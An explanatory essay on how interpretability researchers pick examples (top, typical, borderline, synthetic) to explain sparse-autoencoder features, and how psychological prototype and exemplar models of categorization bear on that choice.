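# Real or idealized examples for explaining a model's internal concepts

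## Internal concepts and the examples used to explain them

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. A network turns an image or a text into numbers, transforms them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces an output such as a category or the next word. Training sets the values used in that arithmetic automatically, and nobody specifies what the intermediate numbers stand for. To find out, researchers pick one part of the network, feed in a large collection of images or texts, record which ones make that part respond, and try to name what those inputs have in common. The name, such as "Arabic script" or "apology", is a guess about a concept that the network formed in training. People who later want to check the guess mostly look at examples too.

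The concept people infer depends heavily on which examples they see. Nine images drawn at random from all those that provoke any response may suggest a wider or vaguer concept than the nine that provoke the strongest response. Researchers can also use a computer to generate an image that maximizes the response, instead of showing real ones.

### Units, features and activations

The simplest part to examine is a unit, one element of the network whose response researchers can measure. A unit can be a single neuron or a channel of an image network, which responds to the same pattern wherever it appears in the image. A unit's activation measures how strongly it responds to a given input. A unit is said to fire when its activation is above zero.

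Individual neurons often don't correspond to a single concept. In the image classifier Inception V1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts. If so, researchers should look for combinations of neurons. The activations of all the neurons in a layer define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, called a feature. The terms are used loosely, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) treats "feature", "neuron" and "activation"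 as interchangeable, depending on context. The difference matters when discussing examples, because a feature is part of the model and its activation is specific to one input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find these directions. It rewrites a layer's activity *x* as a list of feature activations, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from the list:

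*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Here *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature, *f*₁(*x*) is its activation on this input, and *b* is a constant. The SAE computes each activation as a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature can be completely inactive. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt *x* plus a penalty on the total activation, which favors using few features for each input. In their main example, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word).

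The SAE produces numbered directions without labels, so a person or another model has to work out what each one means.

### One feature, from silence to full strength

Suppose one such direction is labeled "apology". This feature and its numbers are invented, though the general shape of its distribution resembles that of real features. Its activation ranges from 0 to 10. Out of a million passages of text, 1,000 activate it. Its activation is below 2 on 900 of those and above 8 on only 20.

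| Kind of example | Passage | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Top | "I am deeply sorry. What I did was wrong, and I apologize to all of you." | 9.7 |
| Typical | "Sorry for the slow reply, the file is attached." | 1.4 |
| Typical | "Unfortunately, the 9:40 train will not run today." | 0.9 |
| Borderline | "I'm sorry for your loss." | 0.2 |
| Negative | "Add the eggs and stir until smooth." | 0 |
| Negative | "It was my fault, and I will pay for the repair." | 0 |

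A top example is a real input that produces one of the feature's strongest activations in a dataset. A typical example produces an activation in the ordinary range of non-zero values, which for this feature is near the bottom of the scale. A borderline example is close to the concept's boundary, and a negative example barely activates the feature or doesn't activate it at all.

The boundary of the human concept may differ from the feature's. English speakers disagree over whether "I'm sorry you feel that way" is an apology, yet the feature might give it a 6. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, a plain admission of fault that doesn't activate the feature. Together, the rows suggest that the feature tracks polite phrases that soften bad news and responds most strongly to effusive apologies. If so, "apology" is the label for a misaligned concept, which is an internal concept that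 differs, on inputs that matter, from the human concept used to label it. A company that counted this feature's activations to learn how often its chatbot admits mistakes would count messages about cancelled trains and miss real admissions.

Real features show the same drift as activation falls. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature barely fires to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that by Templeton and colleagues' own relevance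 ratings, the median text on which this feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge.

The meaning of the weak activations is disputed. Templeton and colleagues list several possibilities. Activation strength could reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how close the input is to the concept's center. The SAE may have separated features imperfectly, or other features may interfere. The label may also be slightly wrong, with the error showing most at low strength. Templeton and colleagues also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most, which is a reason to interpret them correctly first. The LessWrong post replies that a label fitting only the strongest activations limits what people can do with the feature. Both points can be true, because the first is about the effect of a single activation and the second is about how often people using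 the label will meet cases it doesn't fit.

### Two choices that are easy to confuse

Anyone who explains a feature by example chooses between a real input and a constructed one. They also choose whether the example comes from the extreme of the feature's range, the ordinary middle, or the border.

| | Real | Constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Top example | Synthetic image |
| Typical | Random sample of inputs that activate the feature | Average of such inputs |
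| Borderline | Real input on which the feature barely fires | Real input edited until the feature almost falls silent |

To make a synthetic image, also called a feature visualization, a program adjusts an image step by step to raise the activation of the chosen unit. The basic method produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints to make them clearer. An average is also constructed, but it represents the middle of the category and may match no real input. Images are easier to average than sentences. Constructed examples can also cover a range. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, take a real image, turn one feature up or down inside the model, and convert the altered activity back into a picture. They do this because top examples make it impossible to distinguish properties that occur together, such as a pattern's texture and its color.

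Random sampling needs more care than the grid suggests, because the results depend on which pool the examples are drawn from. For "apology", 999 in 1,000 draws from all passages would return a negative example, and nine in ten draws from the activating passages would return a passage that scores below 2. Templeton and colleagues sample from evenly spaced intervals of activation. With five such intervals, the range from 8 to 10 would supply a fifth of the sample although it holds 2% of the activating passages. The LessWrong post criticizes this practice and favors deciles, which each hold the same number of cases.

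Papers differ in which examples they use to explain a feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *SAEVerbalizer* that a prominent method is to have a language model summarize the feature's top examples. The viewer in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also shows the strongest examples by default. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples from every band of activation strength and adds documents on which the feature does not activate.

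The phrase "real or idealized" conflates whether an example is real or synthetic with whether it is typical or extreme. An idealized example is one selected or altered to be clearer than the category's ordinary members. Top examples are idealized by selection and synthetic images by alteration, so a top example is both real and idealized. An experiment that compares top examples with synthetic images varies their origin but uses extreme cases of both, so it doesn't directly test whether typical examples would have worked better than either. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the criticism that synthetic images may hide patterns that reach only, say, 70% of the maximum activation. The same criticism applies to top examples. Psychologists face a related pair of choices in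 their long debate over whether people store a category as one summary, the prototype, or as remembered individual cases, the exemplars.

### The prediction test

Researchers need a measure of what people learn from examples in order to compare different kinds. In a prediction test, a person studies an explanation of a unit or feature, then sees two new inputs and picks the one that activates the unit or feature more. Guessing gives an expected score of 50%. If someone knows the answer for a share *k* of the pairs and guesses on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 80% corresponds to knowing the answer for 60% of the pairs.

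Borowski and colleagues ran the test on channels in the image model Inception V1, with 10 participants in one experiment and 23 in another. Reference images appeared at the sides of the screen. Some activated the channel strongly and, in most conditions, others activated it least. Participants clicked on one of two new photographs in the middle, rated their confidence on a three-point scale, and then learned the right answer. Some trials had no reference images, to measure how well people did without an explanation.

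Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them does not show that it is correct, because an explanation can be persuasive and wrong. This is a particular concern with synthetic images, which the method's designers have worked to make look meaningful. Borowski and colleagues also found that subjective impressions of these images varied greatly between participants. People's predictions, however, can be checked against the network's actual response and scored on the same scale for photographs, synthetic images and verbal labels. Predictions can also test specific claims, such as the view among advocates of synthetic images that these show precisely what causes a unit to fire. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people which of two covered patches in a photograph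 would change the activation more.

How much a test score shows about a participant's understanding depends on the pairs used. Borowski and colleagues took their test photographs from the highest and lowest activations to give participants the best possible chance, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) points out that such curated pairs differ from random ones. With the "apology" feature, anyone who has read the label will choose "Please accept our sincere apologies" over a line from a recipe. A harder pair is "It was my fault, and I will pay for the repair" and "Unfortunately, the 9:40 train will not run today". The label suggests the first sentence, but the correct answer is the second, and only a person who understands what the feature responds to will choose it.

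### Language models as writers and judges

Human experiments are slow, and an SAE can have millions of features. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2, though at the time these were worse than human-written ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) turned the approach into a widely used procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. One model reads 40 short passages that activate a feature and writes a description. Another model uses the description to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions for a million features costs $200. Gu and colleagues run the two-image prediction test with a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, as the participant. They use 1,000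 features and five pairs of images for each, chosen so that the vision model represents the two images similarly overall but the feature's activation differs sharply between them.

A language model judging an explanation can succeed without relying on it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Adding explanations changed the predictions little, apparently because the models could mostly solve the classification task unaided. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common test in which the judge sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether they fit the explanation. The stored passages center on the feature's strongest response, so the middle word is nearly always marked in the genuine cases. A rule that checks only whether the middle word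 is marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges and 0.5 for chance. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. On passages without that cue, one automated judge did far better with the true explanation than with a shuffled one, so the method can work when the test items don't reveal the answer.

The choice of examples also affects the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step of the procedure contributes to the variation in automated scores. For one common score on a small language model, the random draw of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Results from machine judges are therefore only indirect evidence about human learning, and they are strongest when a control with no explanation, or with a shuffled one, scores clearly lower.

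The examples that best teach a person what a feature covers may not be the ones most likely to reveal that the feature departs from its label. Someone who has read twenty effusive apologies will do well on most easy pairs and have no reason to doubt the label "apology". One notice about a cancelled train might add little to that person's average score, but the company would learn from it that its count of admitted mistakes is wrong.

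## Prototype and exemplar models of human categories

Psychologists have debated prototype and exemplar models for half a century. Both sides agree that people judge a new item by its similarity to what they have stored in memory, but they disagree about whether people store one summary or many separate cases. For example, someone who has read twenty effusive apologies might judge the next sentence by comparing it with a summary of those apologies or with the individual apologies.

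### Typical members and a pattern nobody saw

In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues challenged the older view that knowing a category means knowing a rule or definition. They showed that natural categories lack defining features, as Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths recount in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*. Instead, each member shares some features with some of the others, like relatives in a family. Some members are also better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. According to the summary in *RUBubbles as a novel tool to study categorization learning*, the most representative members closely resemble the rest of their category, have the least in common with rival categories, and are usually the first that people learn. This typicality is a judgment about a human category, not a position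 on a feature's activation scale, though a robin could well be a top example for a "bird" feature too.

In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele created artificial categories from patterns of dots. *Perceptual Category Judgment Deficits are Related to Prefrontal Decision Making Abnormalities* describes a later version of the task. A program places nine dots at random to make a prototype, then makes distorted copies by moving every dot in a random direction. Participants see 40 strongly distorted copies for five seconds each, but never the prototype, and are asked only to point to the dot nearest the center. Five minutes later, the experimenter tells them that all the patterns belonged to one category, and they judge whether each of 84 more belongs to it: the prototype four times, 20 slight distortions, 20 new strong ones and 40 unrelated patterns. In experiments of this kind, people often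 accept the unseen prototype at least as readily as the patterns they studied. In 1970, Posner and Keele found that memory for the studied patterns fades faster than memory for the prototype.

People may favor the prototype because they average what they see, but storing individual cases can produce the same preference. Suppose each of the 40 studied patterns lies 2 units from the prototype. Because the program moves the dots independently for each copy, any two copies lie about 2.8 units apart (2 × √2). If similarity is exp(−distance), the prototype's total similarity to the 40 copies is 40 × exp(−2), or about 5.4. A studied pattern gets about 3.3, including its perfect match to itself, and a new strong distortion gets about 2.4. So a person who stored only the 40 copies would still accept the prototype most readily. Rosch's typicality effects follow in the same way, since a central member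 is close to many others. To tell the theories apart, psychologists had to write them as formulas and find cases where their predictions differ.

### The two formulas

Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, set out the two models so that they share everything except what a new item is compared with. An item *x* is a list of values *x*₁, *x*₂, … on dimensions such as size or brightness. The distance between two items is

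*d*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁|*x*₁ − *y*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *y*₂| + …

and their similarity is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*c* × *d*(*x*, *y*)).

In the prototype model, *p* is the average of category A and *q* the average of category B. The probability that a person puts *x* in A is

P(A) = *s*(*x*, *p*) / [*s*(*x*, *p*) + *s*(*x*, *q*)].

In the exemplar model, the person adds up the similarity of *x* to every stored member *a*₁, *a*₂, … of A and every stored member *b*₁, *b*₂, … of B:

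P(A) = [*s*(*x*, *a*₁) + *s*(*x*, *a*₂) + …] / [*s*(*x*, *a*₁) + *s*(*x*, *a*₂) + … + *s*(*x*, *b*₁) + *s*(*x*, *b*₂) + …].

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the exemplar model in 1978 under the name "context model", and Robert Nosofsky extended it in the 1980s into the generalized context model.

The sensitivity *c* sets how fast similarity falls with distance. When *c* is high, only stored cases nearly identical to the new one count for much, which suits a person who can tell the cases apart well. When *c* is close to zero, all stored cases are about equally similar to the new one, so the answer depends on how many cases each category has.

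The weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … represent attention to each dimension. They lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so more attention to one dimension leaves less for the rest. If shape separates two categories and color doesn't, a good learner shifts weight to shape, and two items that differ only in color become almost identical. Top examples in which texture and color always occur together can't guide such a shift, because they don't show which of the two should get more weight.

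### An average can hide a second cluster

Take items that vary on one dimension, with *c* = 1. Category A has members at 1, 1 and 9, and category B has members at 5, 6 and 7. A new item appears at 8.5.

The item is 7.5 units from each of the two A members at 1 and 0.5 units from the A member at 9. Under the exemplar model, its total similarity to A is 2 × exp(−7.5) + exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.608, nearly all of it from the member at 9. Its total similarity to B is exp(−3.5) + exp(−2.5) + exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.335. The probability of A is 0.608 / (0.608 + 0.335), or about 0.64.

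Under the prototype model, the person compares the item with A's average, 3.67, and B's average, 6. The similarities are exp(−4.83) ≈ 0.008 and exp(−2.5) ≈ 0.082, so the probability of A is about 0.09.

| New item at | Exemplar model, P(A) | Prototype model, P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 3.67 (A's average) | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 6 (B's average) | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 8.5 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The models agree at 1 and at 6, in the middle of well-populated regions. They disagree near the lone member at 9 and at 3.67, the average of category A, where it has no members. An average hides a second cluster, and here it also falls where the exemplar model assigns items to the other category. Sensitivity (*c*) changes how strongly the lone member counts. At *c* = 2, the exemplar model gives the item at 8.5 a probability of 0.86, but at *c* = 0.2 it gives 0.42 and misclassifies the item.

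The neuron in Inception V1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars has this structure. It is not known to respond to anything halfway between a cat and a car. Some categories that experts use are scattered too. In *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues measured how similar people find different rocks and concluded that the igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary categories are disorganized and dispersed, without a common center.

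### Early and late in learning

Through the 1980s and 1990s, the exemplar model usually fitted people's answers better than the prototype model. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, suspected that the experiments had favored it. Most experiments used about four items per category, which are easy to memorize, and analyzed answers only after long training. So they fitted both models to each participant's answers at successive stages of learning.

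Their first two experiments, with 32 students each, used six-letter nonsense words such as "gafuzi". Each of two categories had seven words. In one version these were a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. Students saw one word at a time, chose a category and heard whether they were right. Smith and Minda scored each model by its squared error, the sum over all words of the squared difference between the predicted and the observed proportion of answers. The smaller number in each row marks the better model:

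| Categories | Trials | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven words each, one an exception | 1–168 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Seven words each, one an exception | 393–560 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Four poorly separated words each | 393–560 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The exceptions explain the early result. For more than 200 trials, students put them in the wrong category about as reliably as they put ordinary words in the right one, even though they had heard the correct answer for each exception over 16 times. The exemplar model could not fit both the errors and the correct answers. When its settings fit the errors on the exceptions, its predictions for the prototypes were too low by an average of 19%, and when they fit the prototypes, its predictions for the exceptions were too high by 44%. Once the students learned the exceptions, the prototype model failed. In the third experiment, which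 used small categories, the prototype model was never ahead.

Smith and Minda concluded that people start with prototypes and later switch to memorized cases, and that how soon they switch depends on the categories' size and structure. In the second experiment, however, the prototype model's early advantage was significant only for the categories with exceptions.

Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that stored exemplars alone can produce the early pattern, if the model allows people to answer more decisively than summed similarity alone would predict. The extended model raises each category's total similarity to a power γ before comparing them. If one category has twice the total similarity of the other, the model predicts that people will choose it two times out of three when γ is 1, and eight times out of nine when γ is 3.

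Smith and Minda's own categories show why this helps. If attention is equal across the six letters and each mismatched letter halves the similarity, the exemplar model with γ = 1 predicts 84% correct on the prototypes and 42% on the exceptions. With γ = 3, it predicts 99% and 27%. Raising γ widens the gap between the two scores, as needed to fit the data, without any stored average. The prototype model gains nothing from γ, because raising γ in that model has the same effect as raising *c*. It is debatable whether adding γ is fair. It gives the exemplar model another parameter, but people do sometimes pick the likelier answer every time instead of matching the odds. Either way, good performance on prototypes and bad performance on exceptions does not prove that a person has stored a prototype.

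### Rocks and photographs

Artificial words may be a poor guide to how people learn categories from real images. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, tested both models on photographs of ten types of igneous rock. The fairly large categories, with nine training images each, and a second test a week later should have favored the prototype model. The 67 participants, who had little or no experience with rocks, went through all 90 training images six times, with feedback, and 58 returned for the second test.

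The tests included the old images, new ordinary members of the categories, and altered copies of particular training images, which the researchers had rotated, recropped and made slightly lighter or darker. All three kinds lay about equally far from the category averages, so a pure prototype model predicts equal accuracy. But participants did best on the old images, next best on the altered copies and worst on the ordinary new ones, both immediately and after a week. A prototype model with an added rote memory for studied images can explain why participants did best on the old images, but not why they did better on the altered copies than on the ordinary new images, since they had studied neither.

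The exemplar model also had the best overall fit. Nosofsky and colleagues compared the models on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. In the immediate test, it was 39,952 for the exemplar model, 41,090 for the prototype model with rote memory and 45,304 for the pure prototype model. The order was the same a week later. However, the exemplar model underestimated accuracy on the ordinary new images. Nosofsky and colleagues suspect that their 13 dimensions, which include grain size, shininess and the presence of holes, leave out something that people notice.

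Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths had instead found, using 10,000 photographs from ten everyday categories, that prototype models fitted people's choices at least as well as exemplar models. Nosofsky and colleagues point out that the successful prototype models used a distance formula with ten times as many parameters and took their dimensions from image-recognition networks. It was also impossible to know which cats and trucks the participants had seen over their lives. More is known about what people learned from in the rock study, but the photographs are closer to a situation that matters for interpretability, in which a person looks at images illustrating a "dog" feature with an idea of dogs formed over a lifetime.

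### Forgetting as a rival explanation

The dispute over changes during learning continued in 2026. In 2024, Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang gave people 14 nonsense words with the same exception structure, but in one condition each word appeared often at first and then less and less often. Accuracy and the exemplar model's advantage both fell as the gaps between appearances grew. They inferred that people discard old cases that are no longer useful and rely on prototypes instead.

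Hutchinson and colleagues reanalyzed the data using the simpler assumption that stored cases fade. Their model multiplies each exemplar's similarity by a memory strength *t*^(−β), where *t* is the number of trials since the person last saw it. With β = 0.7, the value they used in simulations, a case last seen 14 trials ago has a strength of 0.16, and one last seen 100 trials ago has a strength of 0.04. This model fitted both conditions better than the plain exemplar and prototype models. With one set of parameters for both conditions, its simulated answers reproduced the rise in accuracy under ordinary presentation and the broad decline under the other schedule. A mixture of prototypes and exemplars, which had more parameters, at best matched it.

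Hutchinson and colleagues prefer the forgetting account because it is simpler, but they accept that the data can't rule out the mixture. Little of the data separates the theories, since most of the change in relative fit in their analysis came from the two exception words rather than the other twelve. When Devraj and colleagues removed the exceptions from the design, the exemplar model lost its advantage. That could mean people changed strategy, or only that the remaining words no longer distinguished the strategies.

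### Evidence from the brain

Researchers use brain imaging to address the ambiguity of people's answers. They fit both models to a person's choices, calculate how similar each test item is to the stored representation that each model assumes, and look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with one model's similarity values.

Earlier studies of this type had found signs of either exemplars or prototypes, but not both. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, designed a task to encourage both. In the scanner, 29 people learned two "species" of cartoon animals that varied on eight features. They trained on four animals per species, each of which differed from its prototype on two features. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus tracked the prototype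 model, and activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and lateral parietal cortex tracked the exemplar model. In the final test, only the prototype signals remained.

People's choices changed in the same direction. In the learning phase they classified training animals correctly 83% of the time and new animals at the same distance from the prototype 77% of the time, a difference that a pure prototype model doesn't predict. By the final test the difference was no longer significant, and the prototype model fitted 66% of participants better. Smith and Minda's experiments showed the reverse order, with the prototype model fitting better early and the exemplar model fitting better late. None of the animals were exceptions to their category, so participants never had to memorize one to classify it correctly. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific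 events*, participants learned to associate particular animals with particular scenes, which should have favored the exemplar model, yet the prototype model fitted 41 of 71 people best and the exemplar model 14.

The locations vary between studies. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* reports both kinds of signal in a single-category task, but finds only exemplar signals in the hippocampus. In autistic adolescents, *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* finds prototype signals in the inferior parietal lobule, close to where Bowman and colleagues found exemplar signals. The imaging makes it plausible that one person can hold both kinds of representation, but it doesn't establish a fixed location for each and can't yet show which kind will guide a particular decision.

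*How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* describes a well-known study in which people with amnesia sorted dot patterns about as well as healthy people but were worse at recognizing patterns they had studied. If categories are stored cases, losing the cases should harm both abilities. Exemplar models can explain a larger loss in recognition than in sorting, but chance-level recognition alongside successful sorting is harder to explain. People may also learn the category during the test. In the nine-dot task, 44 of the 84 test patterns cluster around one prototype, and a person could notice that cluster without remembering anything from training.

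### The case that stored exemplars are not enough

J. David Smith, the first author of the 1998 study, has since argued that no theory with stored exemplars alone can explain categorization in people or animals. *Categorization* (Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues, 2016) brings together evidence from monkeys, pigeons and humans. Part of the argument is geometrical. Stored exemplars are spread out, so a new item can't be close to all of them at once, and its total similarity to them levels off near the center of the category. Its similarity to a prototype keeps rising, because a prototype is a single point that the item can get as close to as you like. Macaques that learned families of random shapes kept accepting new shapes more often as the shapes got closer to the prototype. The prototype model fitted these results closely, while the exemplar model predicted too flat a curve and was often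 off by 10 percentage points.

The macaques struggled with exceptions. One animal did 60,000 trials with categories that contained four exceptions in total, and it never learned those four despite 15,000 attempts at them plus 8,000 correction trials. The other two macaques eventually learned the exceptions, which defenders of exemplar theory can fairly cite. Smith and colleagues answer that a monkey would not survive thousands of mistakes about eagles, so its first approach to a category is what matters. They also report simulations in which prototype learners classified 84% of new items correctly and exemplar learners 80%, because averaging removes the accidental details of individual cases.

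That advantage depends on categories having a clear center. If category A has members at 1 and 9 and category B has members at 4 and 6, both averages are 5, so a prototype learner can only guess. Smith and colleagues accept that prototypes don't always work best, and they argue for several systems, including prototypes, exemplars and explicit rules. Murphy (2016), in *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?*, adds that nobody has proposed an exemplar explanation for a number of important findings about concepts. The evidence supports a mixture of the two models. Memory for particular cases clearly affects how people judge new ones, and people often behave as though a category had a center, especially before they have met its exceptions.

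### How people store a category and what to show them

Whether people store prototypes or exemplars does not determine whether researchers should show them an average or real cases. A person who stores averages can compute a good one from real cases, and a person who stores cases can do well with a single one if the category is compact. The experiments also tested memory under conditions unlike those of an explanation. In Smith and Minda's first three experiments, students saw each word between 28 and 70 times, one word at a time. In Borowski and colleagues' prediction tests, the reference images stayed on the screen, so participants could compare a new photograph with each of them and had little to remember.

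The formulas do predict what people will learn from different displays. Suppose a person sees only the average of each category. Each sum in the exemplar formula then has one term, so the formula becomes identical to the prototype formula. Both models give the item at 8.5 a probability of 0.09 of belonging to A. If the person had seen every member instead, the prototype model would still give 0.09, but the exemplar model would give 0.64.

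Under the prototype model, the best small set of real cases has the same average as the whole category, while under the exemplar model it covers each cluster. Showing A's members at 1 and 9 without the duplicate keeps the exemplar model's output at 0.64 but moves the average from 3.67 to 5. Showing only the two members at 1 cuts the exemplar model's output to 0.003. A small random sample could easily contain only those two, because most of A's members are at 1.

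More cases help a prototype learner by making the average more accurate, but the returns diminish quickly, since it takes four times as many randomly drawn cases to halve the expected error. Each further case can help an exemplar learner if it falls in a region the others don't cover and the person remembers it or can still see it. In *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues used an exemplar model to look for the best rocks to teach with, and several of the model's predictions held. Only training experiments can show whether people learn as the prototype or exemplar model predicts.

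Neither model helps much in locating a category's boundary if the display contains only members. Hampton notes that people agree on the center of a category, while its boundary may be vague and disputed. Both formulas also need a category B for comparison, so a person who sees nine top examples and no negative ones has to imagine the alternative. They might imagine a recipe, even though the feature's real boundary lies between a cancelled train and an admission of fault.

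## Central, ideal and extreme members of a category

The alternative people have in mind also affects which member of a category they consider the best example. That example is often called the "prototype", a word with at least three meanings: the average member, the ideal member for some purpose, or a caricature that exaggerates whatever separates the category from a rival.

Suppose the foods that dieters eat average 150 calories a serving. The ideal diet food has none, because dieters want to lose weight. Unlike the average and the ideal, the caricature depends on the contrasting foods. Compared with ordinary snacks, which average 400 calories, a caricature of a diet food has fewer calories than the average diet food, perhaps 80. Compared with the foods allowed on a fasting day, which average 30, it has more, perhaps 220.

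### Categories built around a goal

In 1985, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied separately how averages and ideals affect which members people consider good examples of a category. He used ordinary categories, such as birds, and goal-derived categories, which people form to serve a purpose. People rated how good an example each member was, how similar it was to the other members, how well it served the category's ideal and how often they had met it as a member of the category. In the goal-derived categories, members closer to the ideal were rated as better examples, while similarity to the other members made little difference after he allowed for the other factors, although both made a difference in the ordinary categories.

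Celery is an excellent example of a diet food because it has so few calories, even though most diet foods have more. Ideals also influence natural categories, at least among people who have a use for those categories. *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition* (Davis and Love, 2008) cites a study in which tree experts rated trees as more typical the less weedy they were. The evidence is mainly behavioral, and according to *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality*, there is little evidence so far about how the brain produces typicality based on ideals.

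### Caricatures and rival categories

Goldstone (1993), in *Evidence for Interrelated and Isolated Concepts from Prototype and Caricature Classifications*, tested when people find the caricature easier to classify than the central member. In his first experiment, 26 students sorted figures made of seven vertical bars into four categories. Each category had its own long bar, which was 2 units high on a quarter of the trials, 3 on half and 5 on the rest, so 3 was the central value and 5 the caricature. Goldstone told one group to form an image of each category and the other to look for features that distinguished the categories.

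The students generally sorted caricatures faster than central members. This advantage was larger in the group that looked for distinguishing features, although both groups saw the same kinds of figures, so the fact that a longer bar is easier to spot may not fully explain it. In a second experiment, with 24 students, the advantage was also larger in the group whose categories alternated often. In that group, a figure followed another from its own category 7% of the time, compared with 31% in the other group.

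Labels also affect whether people classify a caricature better than the central face. When people sort faces into "club members" and "not club members", the caricature has a clear advantage only in the "not club members" category. A display that divides images into those that activate a unit and those that don't also defines one category as the negation of the other.

Davis and Love asked whether contrast between categories changes what people think the average member of a category is. Their 188 students learned four categories of rectangles, which varied in height and in the position of a line along the base. On average, neighboring categories differed by 6 mm on one of these measures. Some students only had to choose between categories that differed in height, others only between categories that differed in the position of the line, and the rest needed both measures. Afterwards, everyone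 adjusted rectangles to match the average member of each category.

Students in the one-measure groups placed the average 1.7 mm too far from the rival category on the measure they had needed, and 0.7 mm too close to the other categories on the measure they had not needed. Students who had needed both measures exaggerated each by about 0.9 mm. Students also rated rectangles farther from the rival as more typical, and in the one-measure groups this effect was almost six times as strong on the measure they had needed as on the other.

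Memory doesn't always exaggerate. In the experiment in *Object Feature Memory Is Distorted by Category Structure*, people memorized where pictures of birds and other things appeared in an array, and later remembered individual birds as closer to the birds' average location than they were. But people seem to exaggerate the differences they use to tell categories apart. Davis and Love report in *Memory for category information is idealized through contrast with competing options* that changing the available answers also distorts how people perceive energy sources and political categories.

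Their 2008 paper proposes a model in which each category has a center, and items closer to the center activate the category more strongly. The model moves the center toward the category's members. When an item from the rival category activates the center too strongly, the model corrects the error by moving the center away from that item. The rival category's items all lie on one side, so the center ends up farther from them than the category's true average. Early in training, the average member produces the strongest activation, but later a more extreme member does.

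### The argument that the strongest input is the prototype

Image classifiers also learn by reducing their errors, so it is tempting to look for a concept's prototype at the top of a unit's activation scale. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Activation measures how fully an input belongs to the concept.
2. The input that belongs most fully is the best example.
3. The best example represents the rest.

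If all three hold, one well-chosen image could explain a unit.

### Activation as degree of membership

Psychologists treat category membership as a matter of degree. Barsalou (1983) describes a continuum from prototypical members through unclear cases to prototypical nonmembers. The scale of the invented "apology" feature looks similar, running from effusive apologies down to a recipe.

One objection is that activation can rise for reasons unrelated to membership. A unit might only multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results, with mid-gray counted as zero. Doubling the contrast of a striped image would then double the activation, but the image wouldn't be twice as striped. Membership also has an upper limit, while activation can keep rising. A penguin is an unusual bird, but it is fully a bird. Activation also doesn't distinguish between examples that score 0. The recipe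 and the plain admission of fault both score 0, although the recipe clearly isn't an apology and the admission arguably is.

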